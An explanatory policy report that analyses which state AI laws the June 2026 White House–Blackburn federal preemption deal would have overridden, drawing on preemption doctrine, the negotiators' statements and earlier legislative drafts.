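# Which state AI laws the June 2026 White House–Blackburn preemption deal would override

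## How federal law overrides state law, and why the talks began

The White House–Blackburn preemption deal was a package of technology legislation that the Trump administration and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated in June 2026. It would have overridden some state laws on artificial intelligence. In exchange, according to the first account of the talks, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and age-verification requirements, all of which Blackburn wanted. The Senate version of KOSA requires online platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to minors, and the NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness.

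States acted on AI well before Congress did. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Most of these laws were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. Nobody outside the June talks could tell which state laws the deal would override, because the negotiators had published no text. "What's going to make or break the deal is the language of preemption," Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

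### Express, conflict and field preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes the three forms that courts recognize.

In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into a statute naming the state laws that must give way. Conflict preemption applies without such a clause, when nobody could obey both laws at once or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. The Supreme Court's standard example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil, which would override a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left states no room to regulate.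 Nuclear safety and the registration of immigrants are two such fields. In a preempted field, even a state law that agrees with the federal one is invalid. For that reason, the Court in 2012 struck down an Arizona statute that made it a state crime to break a federal registration rule.

A federal statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Court decided that the preemption clause in the federal auto-safety statute did not cover a lawsuit over a missing airbag. It still held that the suit was preempted, because federal regulators had meant to give carmakers a choice of restraints. By the same reasoning, a Blackburn package with a narrow preemption clause could have overridden state laws outside that clause.

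Express preemption was the form that mattered for AI companies. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so state AI rules had little federal law to conflict with and no obvious federal field to intrude on. Overriding many of them at once therefore required an express preemption clause in a federal statute.

### One invented state law under four federal rules

Suppose a state passes a chatbot law with three duties. Companies must check each user's age against a government ID, let parents switch the chatbot off overnight, and publish annual tests of whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon. Suppose Congress then passes an act on children and chatbots that requires a reasonable age check but not an ID, requires the same overnight switch, and has no rule about weapons.

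What survives depends on how Congress treats state law:

| Federal approach | ID check (stricter than the federal rule) | Overnight switch (same as the federal rule) | Weapons tests (no federal rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: states may be stricter | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Ceiling: states may not be stricter | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Subject-matter preemption: no state laws on the topics the act covers | Falls | Falls | Stands |
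| Moratorium: no state AI laws for a fixed period | Unenforceable until the period ends | Unenforceable until the period ends | Unenforceable until the period ends |

The overnight switch matters to anyone who wants to enforce the duty, even though companies owe the same duty either way. Some federal clauses bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. The Supreme Court has read such clauses to leave matching state duties in place, and it lets states award damages for breaching those duties even where federal law offers none. If federal law overrides the matching state duty too, an injured family has only the remedies that Congress provides.

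A moratorium would produce the outcome in the bottom row of the table even if Congress never passed the children's act. That would be unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of new technologies and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. But the federal rule can be weak. Less than a month after Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling rules and substituted a far weaker federal standard.

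Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue that a bare moratorium has a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court requires a preemptive law to regulate private actors, not just forbid states to legislate. The Congressional Research Service describes a looser test, which a clause passes if its best reading gives private parties a right. The Court has treated the federal ban on state airline-price rules as giving airlines a right to operate free of those rules. A drafter could try to frame a moratorium as giving AI developers a similar right, so the objection is serious but might not succeed.

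### "Relates to," "covers" and "conflicts with"

In practice, the parties litigate what each topic covers, which is presented in the table as agreed. A word or two in the clause can settle the dispute.

"Related to" is the broadest of the common formulas. It overrides a state law that has a connection with the federal subject or refers to it. Congress barred states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Court applied those words to state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. Under a similar clause for trucking, it struck down a state rule that made tobacco sellers use delivery companies that verified who received the package. Both clauses applied even though the states had not set fares or routes. A "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" effect is not enough, however, and Congress can add words that narrow the clause. In the invented state, a federal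 bar on laws "related to" age verification would override the ID check, and it might also override a separate privacy law on how long companies may keep the ID scans.

A preemption clause that uses the word "covering" overrides less state law. The federal railroad-safety statute lets states regulate until a federal rule covers the same subject, which the Court read to mean that the rule must "substantially subsume" the subject. In a case about a collision at a crossing, federal speed limits preempted the claim that the train had gone too fast, but the claim that the crossing lacked proper warning devices went ahead because the federal rules on crossings did not cover that subject fully enough.

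A clause that overrides only state laws that "conflict with" the federal act overrides the least state law, since the Constitution already displaces those laws. The state's ID check would probably survive it, because a company can satisfy both laws by checking IDs. A court could still override the ID check with a ruling like *Geier*, that Congress had deliberately left companies free to choose their method. But in *Williamson v. Mazda*, where regulators had let carmakers choose between two kinds of seatbelt, the Court allowed a suit demanding one of them because the choice had not been a significant aim of the regulation. Congress can remove the doubt by providing, as it did for electronic money transfers, that a more protective state law does not count as inconsistent, so that the federal act sets only a minimum.

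The scope of preemption also depends on the noun Congress uses. When Congress preempts state "requirements," courts usually include the duties that judges enforce in injury suits. When it preempted "a law or regulation" on boat safety, the Supreme Court held that this overrode only enacted rules and that injured boaters could still sue. The same choice of words could decide a family's suit against a chatbot company.

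Courts used to read ambiguous federal laws in the states' favor, presuming that Congress had not meant to displace the states' traditional powers. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that this presumption might lead judges to read the 2025 moratorium narrowly. The presumption has weakened since 2016, when the Supreme Court suggested that it does not apply to clauses that expressly preempt state law. Several federal appeals courts have followed, although one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated.

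### The 2025 moratorium

The House wrote its moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax-and-spending bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, stresses that the bar applied whether or not a state law conflicted with a federal one. He describes the bar as total, which slightly overstates its reach, since the text exempted laws that mainly facilitated AI and some generally applicable laws. Still, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

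The Senate was considering the bill under budget rules that allow passage by simple majority but only for provisions with a budgetary effect. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. The Texas Tribune reported that states could draw on a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they did not regulate AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk.

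Blackburn was among the Republicans most opposed to the moratorium. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI imitations, and she did not want Congress to undo it. On June 29, 2025, she announced a compromise with Cruz. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the moratorium would last five years and that states could still protect children online and artists' voices, as long as their laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

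That proviso could have undone the carve-out. In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis published the same night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. They thought the most likely reading was that the amendment failed to protect the laws Blackburn had negotiated for. They acknowledged that other readings were possible, but said companies would go to court over it in any case.

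The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn told Axios (2025) that the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection. She argued that Congress first had to pass preemptive federal laws, including KOSA and rules on online privacy. Until then, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." She then joined Cantwell and others in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. According to Inside Privacy, Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, and by then 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium.

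The Next Web's article on the 2026 talks, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, wrongly dates the 99–1 vote to "earlier this year," but it took place in 2025. The article also describes Blackburn's package as blocking state laws for three years, a term Axios had reported for a different bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

### The defense bill, and who negotiated in 2026

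Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching it to the must-pass annual defense bill, and Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but said Republicans were still looking at other places. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month, but the order still relied on Congress to set a national standard.

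Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed both failures to sponsors asking Congress to block the states without offering a meaningful federal standard in return. Opponents had ranged from child-safety groups to Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. That explanation is consistent with Blackburn's July 2025 statement, which in effect set conditions for her support. The 2026 package met some of them. It included KOSA, but the list of measures her office gave reporters did not include a general privacy law.

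Blackburn led the Senate side of the talks. She had released her own long draft AI bill in March 2026, and she said she aimed to protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. She was also seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee, and Trump had not endorsed anyone in the race. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that he thought a legislative victory would help her at home. He also thought her abrupt withdrawal in 2025 had strained her relations with Cruz, making the White House the more likely broker.

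The administration wanted a single national standard to replace the states' separate ones, after failing twice to get one. Mitchell names four officials who presented the package to child-safety groups in June: Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council; Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy; Walker Barrett, an adviser to the chief of staff; and Sarah Gesiriech, the first lady's policy director. Kratsios had backed the 2025 moratorium, as had Microsoft and Meta.

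White House factions disagreed over how much state law any deal should displace, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Cochrane told Mitchell that some still wanted a "maximalist" version, which his institute would oppose. A White House official told her that the administration had taken no position on the proposals it was discussing.

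## What the negotiators said the deal would override

Blackburn and her office described subject-matter preemption, under which states could no longer legislate on the topics in the federal package but could still legislate on others. But people familiar with a June 8 White House meeting said officials there had raised the option of overriding a much wider range of state laws on children's online safety. Blackburn's list of topics on which states could not legislate also grew, from the subjects of three bills on June 8 to four policy areas on June 17.

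None of these accounts included the text of the deal. On the day of Blackburn's speech, *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) still listed the breadth of the preemption among the details that "remain unknown to the public."

### Three bills: Blackburn's office, June 8–9

A Blackburn spokesperson gave the first account on June 8, telling Axios that the senator was working with the White House "to finalize legislative text." The package would contain the Senate's KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age-verification rules, which the office presented as protections for "kids, creators, and communities." The spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety."

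That denial ruled out very little, because a package that overrode nine in ten state child-safety laws would still not be blanket preemption of all of them.

Blackburn spokesperson Audrey Cook was more specific, saying in a statement to Politico that the plan would stop states only from legislating on "the same subject matter addressed in the package" (*White House's new push to block state AI laws*, 2026). Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* took this to mean that the package would override a state AI law only if both covered the same area. The article contrasted that approach with broader proposals to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models.

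This three-bill account is on the record and comes from the office that was leading the Senate side. But Cook spoke for only one party to an unfinished negotiation. A White House official neither confirmed nor disputed the account, telling Axios only that the administration "continues to proactively engage across government and industry."

The effect of Cook's formula also depends on how broadly one defines a subject. KOSA's subject could be platforms' duty of care to minors, or it could be children's online safety in general. Suppose a state requires chatbots to remind teenagers every few hours that they are talking to a machine. The deal would override that law under the second definition, but probably not under the first. It is unclear from the statement which definition the negotiators had in mind.

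The age-verification part was even vaguer, because the office named no bill. Two sources told Mitchell that the package would include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores and developers verify users' ages. Child-safety groups were still lobbying to add the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks on pornography sites. If the final package had contained only the app-store bill, courts would have had to decide whether a state law requiring age checks on pornography sites concerned "the same subject matter." A company challenging the state law would have argued that it did, because both laws dealt with age verification, while the state would have argued that the federal law's subject was app stores.

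Mitchell also reported that Blackburn said preemption would be limited to matters "related to" the child-safety bills. In a statute, that phrase would make the clause very broad, as the airline cases show, but here it is Mitchell's paraphrase and so is weak evidence of what the negotiators were drafting.

### The White House meetings of June 8

White House officials met separately that Monday with child-safety groups and with technology companies. The Washington Post was the first to report the meeting with the child-safety groups. Four organizations attended: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Zweifel-Keegan describes the first three as conservative and the fourth as nonpartisan. The four White House officials at that meeting were Kratsios, Baasch, Barrett and Gesiriech.

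Apple, Meta, Google and xAI sent representatives to the industry meetings, according to one of the people who spoke to Politico. Officials wanted to know whether the companies would accept children's safety rules together with preemption. The companies all favored preemption but disagreed about the rules. Apple and Google had opposed the App Store Accountability Act, while Meta had campaigned for it in Congress and the states.

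Sources familiar with the child-safety meeting told Mitchell that the officials presented five points:

1. The first concerned KOSA.
2. The second and third concerned preemption of state AI laws.
3. The fourth and fifth concerned app-store accountability and app developers.

The two preemption points contained a narrow proposal and a broad one. The narrow proposal would override state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act. The broad proposal extended to children's safety laws more generally. It covered all state social-media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and "state GUARD Acts," the state counterparts to a federal bill that would protect minors from AI chatbots.

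The broad proposal is hard to reconcile with the statement from Blackburn's office. Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at the American Principles Project who attended, told Politico that officials called the package "a baseline" and expected to negotiate additions. It did not include the federal GUARD Act. The advocates asked for that bill or another rule on children's use of chatbots, and Schweppe thought the officials were "receptive on the idea." Together, the two reports suggest that the opening proposal would have overridden state chatbot laws without enacting the federal chatbot bill. Officials could have replied that KOSA already dealt with chatbots, but neither report records that reply.

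Schweppe said the advocates felt the proposal would override most state child-safety rules for technology. They would accept that only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced the state ones. Some pressed the officials to narrow the preemption.

Schweppe was the only attendee to describe the meeting under his own name, and advocacy groups that wanted narrower preemption had some reason to describe the opening proposal in its broadest form. Politico relied on five people familiar with the negotiations and Mitchell on an unstated number, and their sources may overlap. Still, the two articles agree on the bills, the officials and the attendees, and both report that the officials raised preemption of state child-safety laws. Only Mitchell lists in detail what the broad proposal covered.

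The White House did not deny any of it. An official told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional" and meant to gather feedback. "Nothing was agreed to," the official said, adding that the White House had no position on the proposals discussed. Biometric Update noted that the offices represented at the meetings had reportedly expressed support for KOSA and the app-store bill. These accounts are compatible, since White House aides can favor a bill before the president endorses it. The five points are therefore evidence of what some officials were considering in early June, but poor evidence of what the administration would have signed.

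The five points do not include the NO FAKES Act, although Blackburn's office named it the same day. The most likely explanation is that officials were meeting with child-safety groups and had little reason to discuss musicians' voices with them.

### Four areas: Blackburn's speech of June 17

Blackburn described the bill nine days later at an AI conference in Washington. According to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, she said it would focus on "four Cs": children's safety online, content creators, communities facing high electric rates and job loss, and censorship and bias in how companies train AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* credits the phrase to Mike Davis, a conservative operative.

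Blackburn said, "States will not be able to legislate on these areas." She had been working on the bill with Kratsios and David Sacks, whom MLex describes as a White House leader on AI policy. She said the bill would contain the text of KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. Details could emerge as early as the following week. She took no questions, so the audience could not ask about the limits of each area.

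The four-area account is wider than the one her office had given:

| Subject of the state law | Blackburn's office, June 8–9 | Proposals at the White House meeting, as sources described them | Blackburn's speech, June 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' duties to minors | Closed to states | Closed to states | Closed to states |
| Age verification | Closed to states | Closed to states | Not named, but probably part of children's online safety |
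| Chatbots used by minors | Not named | Closed to states | Not named, but possibly part of children's online safety |
| Digital replicas of voice and likeness | Closed to states | Not reported | Closed to states |
| Electric rates and job loss | Not named | Not reported | Closed to states |
| Censorship and bias in AI training | Not named | Not reported | Closed to states |
| Consumer protection outside the closed areas | Not named | Not reported | Open to states |

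Zweifel-Keegan had noticed part of this gap after the first reports. He said the three bills let Blackburn's office claim progress on children, creators and communities, but that her fourth priority, the alleged censorship of conservative views by AI models, was missing. That priority was included again on June 17.

Blackburn's office had said that the three bills would protect communities. In the speech, protecting communities meant dealing with electricity bills and layoffs, but none of the three bills addresses either problem. A state legislator who had read only the June 8 statement would have had no reason to think that a law on data centers' power costs was at risk.

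The area covering creators may also have widened beyond the voices and likenesses that the NO FAKES Act protects. MLex described it as "intellectual property protection for content creators," which could include state rules on using books or songs to train AI models. The wording is the reporter's, so it is unclear whether Blackburn intended anything that broad.

The same caution applies to the whole list, which MLex mostly paraphrases. Her quoted remarks support two readings. She said the preemption "only covers what is in the bill," then immediately said that states could not legislate "on these areas." Suppose the bill's only provision on jobs required companies to report layoffs caused by AI. If preemption covered only that provision, states would lose little beyond their own reporting rules. If it covered the whole area of job loss, they might also lose the power to tax companies that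 replace workers or to require retraining.

The package may have grown between the two dates, or Blackburn's office may have mentioned only the bills that already had names and left out provisions from her own March draft. Either way, the speech is the better guide to her position in mid-June because it came later and from the senator herself. The office's statement is clearer about the legal test.

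She called the regulation "light touch" and said of the preemption, "We've struck a good balance on that." Melanie Sachs, a Maine state representative who had led an effort to pause data-center construction, was in the audience and told the conference, "There's no such thing as a light touch for preemption."

### What states would keep

Blackburn said states could still regulate AI through their attorneys general on consumer protection and other issues outside the four areas. MLex reports no further exceptions.

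For laws well outside the four areas, the carve-out adds nothing, because a subject-matter clause would not override them anyway. It would matter most where consumer protection overlaps with one of the four, and there Blackburn's words are ambiguous. Attorneys general often sue technology companies over harm to children under general consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. In the same speech, Blackburn praised one such case, which New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta partly under the state's consumer-protection statute. She said that lawsuits in New Mexico and California had helped to show "Big Tech they have a responsibility to consumers."

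It is unclear whether a suit like New Mexico's would survive the deal, because it concerns both consumer protection, which states would keep, and children's online safety, which they would lose. As MLex reported the remark, states would keep consumer protection "and other issues outside those four key areas." That wording places consumer protection outside the four areas, so a suit about children's safety might not qualify. A well-drafted carve-out would say expressly that state laws of general application remain in force even when a state applies them to one of the four areas, but Blackburn did not say whether hers would.

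She also spoke of states acting "through their attorneys general," who enforce laws that legislatures write. The deal could let an attorney general apply an existing fraud statute to a chatbot company but bar the legislature from passing a new statute about chatbots.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices nationally, was to be the main enforcer of the federal rules. Blackburn said it would handle "much of this," and MLex described its role as the leading one. State attorneys general might also have been able to sue, as they can under the existing federal law on children's online privacy. If the package had followed that model, a state could have enforced the federal standard after losing its own. Otherwise, the protection of children in that state would have depended on how actively the FTC enforced the rules.

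Neither Blackburn nor her office addressed private lawsuits in these accounts. Both spoke of stopping states from "legislating," which on its face means passing statutes and doesn't cover the duties that judges enforce in injury cases. But speakers rarely have the Supreme Court's boating decision in mind when they choose such words, and the bill's wording would have determined its effect on those lawsuits.

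All three accounts also omit state laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. By Blackburn's description, those laws would stand because they fall outside her four areas. But no express carve-out would protect them, so a company could still argue that they obstruct the purposes of the federal act.

### The disagreement inside the White House

The White House had not decided how much state law it wanted to override. Politico reported after the June 8 meetings that the administration might still seek to block a wide range of state AI rules, or might settle for overriding them on narrow issues such as verifying social-media users' ages. Axios and Cochrane described White House factions divided over this question.

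On June 8, officials proposed one clause limited to conflicting state laws and another that would override most state protections for children online. That would be consistent with an administration that had not chosen between the two approaches, but the proposals could equally have been an opening bid that officials expected to cut back. Schweppe's impression was that they were "trying to piece together something that they think could actually get 60 votes," the number needed to overcome a Senate filibuster.

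Blackburn said in a statement to Axios that the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care," which the House version of KOSA lacked. Sources had expected the president to weigh in on the package early in the week of June 17, Mitchell wrote, but he had not publicly endorsed it when her article appeared.

An early version of Mitchell's article, citing two sources, listed "narrow preemption of state laws" among the contents of the package. The revised version says that the package "will narrow preemption of state laws." The first phrase describes a limited clause, while the second could mean that the negotiators were cutting back a broader one. The difference may only be an editor's change, and it is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

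Blackburn seems to have moved toward the White House on children's safety. In an article on the two sides' earlier proposals, The Daily Signal described her legislation as setting a floor for child-safety protections and the White House framework as setting a ceiling. A floor would let states pass stricter laws, but she said in her speech that states "will not be able to legislate" on children's online safety, which would prevent them from doing so unless the bill contained an exception she didn't mention.

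Thayer (2026), an outside observer who runs the Digital Progress Institute, described a milder deal than Blackburn did. In *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, he concluded from public reports that she and the White House were exploring conflict preemption, which he defined as displacing only state laws that "directly interfere with federal law." Under this approach, states could fill gaps in the federal rules, and private lawsuits could proceed where they were consistent with federal law. Thayer favored this over both a federal floor and preempting the whole field.

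Thayer's reading has some support, because the narrow proposal at the June 8 meeting concerned conflicting laws. However, it does not fit what Blackburn or her office said. The invented state's overnight switch requirement matches the federal duty, so it would survive under Thayer's version, but a bar on legislating about the same subject would override it. Thayer wrote a month after the speech and cited no draft, so his article is better evidence of what a supporter hoped for than of what the negotiators had agreed.

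### The reported three-year freeze

The Next Web reported that Blackburn's package has a three-year term, which is almost certainly a mistake. That term would make the package a moratorium, which is a different kind of deal from the one her office described.

The Next Web attributes three features to the Blackburn deal: three years of preemption, the formal establishment of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a duty on some developers to deal with risks before they release a model. It cites Axios for its account of the talks, but Axios had listed all three, in one sentence, as features of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, a separate bipartisan proposal in the House. Axios had mentioned that draft to say that it was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

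Reports from before the talks became public confirm that the three-year term came from the House draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared on June 4, four days before the first account of the Blackburn negotiations. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* said the House draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" during those three years. Biometric Update covered both efforts in one article and gave the three-year term only for the House draft.

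The Next Web's version is also inconsistent, since the article later describes the deal as subject-matter preemption affecting specific areas. No time limit appears in the statements from Blackburn's office, the reports of the June 8 meetings or MLex's account of her speech. The negotiators could have discussed a time limit in private, but no one involved reported one.

The error matters to the states because a three-year freeze on AI regulation would have covered many more laws than Blackburn described, but those laws could have taken effect again when it ended. A bar on state laws about specific subjects, with no expiry date, would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

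## The written drafts behind the talks

No text of the deal was public in June, so the best guides to its preemption clause are four earlier documents. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, and the White House framework of March 20, 2026, set out the administration's starting position, and Blackburn's March draft sets out hers. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who were not reported to be part of the talks, released the fourth document in the House on June 4.

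The documents differ most on children's safety. Blackburn's March draft let states pass stricter protections for minors than the federal ones, the opposite of what she described in June.

| Document | State laws displaced | State laws spared | Duration | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, Section 8 (instructions for a proposal to Congress) | AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy | Child safety; data-center infrastructure; a state's own purchase and use of AI | No end date | Ceiling |
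| White House framework | AI laws that impose "undue burdens," and all regulation of AI development | Generally applicable laws, including those on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; a state's own use of AI | No end date | Ceiling |
| March draft | Laws that conflict with its rules on minors' online safety; probably many digital-replica laws | Stricter protections for minors; chatbot laws at least as protective as the federal rules; generally applicable laws | No end date | Floor for minors' safety and chatbots |
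| House draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Generally applicable laws; common-law remedies; rules on deployment and use | Three years | Ceiling on development, even where no federal rule applies |

### Section 8 of the executive order

Section 8 of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the president's advisers on AI and on science to write a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that "conflict with the policy set forth in this order." Section 8 does not itself override any state law.

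In most preemption clauses, the word "conflict" protects the states, because a company can usually obey both the state and the federal law. Here it would have made state laws easier to override, because they had to be consistent with a policy, which Section 2 defines as keeping American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework." Almost any rule that costs developers money is in tension with that policy. If Congress had copied those words into a statute, judges would have had to decide how much burden was too much.

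Trump then told the advisers not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on three topics: child safety, computing and data-center infrastructure, and a state government's own purchase and use of AI. He allowed for further exceptions. The data-center exception did not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms," so the advisers could still recommend a federal law that sped up permits for all kinds of construction.

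These carve-outs apply only to the proposal to Congress. Other sections of the order create a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and direct the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose laws it finds "onerous." Neither section exempts child-safety laws.

Six months later, by the advocates' account, White House officials raised the option of overriding state social-media protections for children and state chatbot laws. Section 8 had ruled that out. The change created no legal problem, since a president can depart from his own instructions to his staff, and the order gives states no rights they could enforce in court. But it makes the carve-outs a poor guide to what the administration would have accepted in June. The administration may have changed its position because the June package offered federal child-safety rules in exchange, which the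 December order did not.

The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump argued might force AI models to produce false results.

### The White House framework

The White House sent Congress its recommendations in the four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains no statutory language. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework did not endorse a specific bill or resolve the old disputes over protecting children and overriding state law.

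Its last part asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." It then lists three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and a matter of national security;
- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it;
- penalize AI developers when a third party breaks the law with their models.

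The first item would bar states from regulating an entire topic. The second could override a rule that requires employers to assess the risks of résumé-screening software but not of human screeners. The third would stop a state from fining the maker of an image generator for illegal pictures a customer made with it.

The framework's carve-outs are narrower than those in the December order, which spared "child safety protections" without qualification. The framework preserves states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability" (those that apply whether or not anyone uses AI), "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers." A ban on child sexual abuse material qualifies, an example the White House gives. The invented state's overnight switch probably does not qualify, because it applies only to chatbots.

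"Particular laws" is better read as covering only generally applicable laws, because the framework's recommendations on children repeat that limit, calling for Congress to spare the states' "own generally applicable laws protecting children." States could still argue that the phrase means specific child-protection statutes, even ones written for AI.

The carve-out for data centers shrank too. In December it covered their infrastructure in general, but by March it covered only zoning laws and the states' authority over where to put AI facilities. A rule on who pays for a data center's new power lines would have lost its protection because it is not a zoning law. The White House also asked Congress to ensure that data centers did not raise households' electricity costs. Such a federal rule would fit with Blackburn's later statement that states could not legislate on electric rates.

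The White House proposed federal rules on some subjects to accompany preemption. It wanted age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, though a parent's word could be enough, and it wanted those services to adopt features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. On digital replicas, it recommended only that Congress "consider" a federal right against unauthorized copies of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. The recommendation does not specify whether that right would replace state ones.

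It proposed almost nothing to replace state rules on catastrophic risk, beyond saying that national security agencies should be able to understand the capabilities of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and plan for any concerns. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observed that frontier risks were not a major focus. The bar on regulating AI development would therefore have removed state safety rules for those models without replacing them with federal ones. For frontier developers, the result would have been much like the 2025 moratorium, but without an end date.

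The framework is the best evidence of how much state law the White House wanted to override before it had to bargain. It fits the broader of the two proposals officials reportedly presented on June 8. But no account of the June talks mentions a bar on state regulation of AI development, which was the clearest demand in the framework. The White House may have dropped that demand to get an agreement or left it for another bill.

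The administration also seems to have changed its position on liability. In March it warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. By June, Blackburn was saying the administration had signaled support for a duty of care toward minors, a standard likely to lead to lawsuits over what counts as reasonable.

### Blackburn's March draft

Blackburn released her draft two days before the White House framework. The press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called for "one federal rulebook" to solve "the patchwork of state laws." The bill's formal title, which abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI, begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. The clauses on children and chatbots displace very little state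 law, although the press release and title suggest broad preemption.

**Children's online safety.** Section 441 applies to Title IV, which contains KOSA and a separate rule on the algorithms that choose what users see. It overrides a state law "only to the extent that" the law conflicts with the title, and it allows states to pass laws giving minors greater protection. That permission makes the federal rules a floor. It would also have prevented platforms from using the argument that succeeded in *Geier*, that Congress had deliberately chosen a lighter duty to leave them free.

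That sentence covers only minors, while the algorithm rule protects users of all ages. The rule would require platforms to tell people about algorithms that use their personal data and let them switch to one that does not. A state that wanted a stricter rule for adults could rely only on the conflict test.

**Chatbots.** Title V, the GUARD Act, would make companies verify every chatbot user's age and keep minors away from AI companions, which simulate friendship or emotional support. Chatbots would also have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Section 505(e) leaves in force any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as these rules. That includes state duties that only match the federal ones, so a state could keep its own remedies for violations.

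The clause is harder to apply to a law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Suppose a state lets teenagers use AI companions with a parent's consent, but requires the company to alert the parent if the teenager mentions suicide. The federal ban on minors' use is stricter than the state's consent rule, but the title contains no duty to alert parents. Section 505(e) does not specify whether courts should compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Even if the state law failed the comparison, the clause would not override it, because it only preserves state laws. The company would still have to show that the state law conflicts with federal law.

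**Injury suits and general laws.** Two other sections are headed "Preemption." One of them, Section 734, is in a title that would let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers over defective products. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Blackburn's office, describes these lawsuits but not the preemption section. Injury suits normally rest on state law, so the wording of Section 734 would matter a great deal to people harmed by AI products.

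The other is Section 1701, in the final title. According to the office's summary, the act would not preempt "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence." This carve-out does not itself displace any state law. A company might argue that by exempting general laws, Congress meant to override laws written for AI, but that would be difficult to reconcile with Section 505(e), which expressly preserves state chatbot laws.

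The draft's table of contents lists no preemption section for the titles on AI-related layoffs, political bias and data centers' power costs. These titles match the parts of Blackburn's June speech that the three bills don't cover. The March press release already grouped the bill's contents under "4 Cs." In June, she was probably describing a revised version of the same bill.

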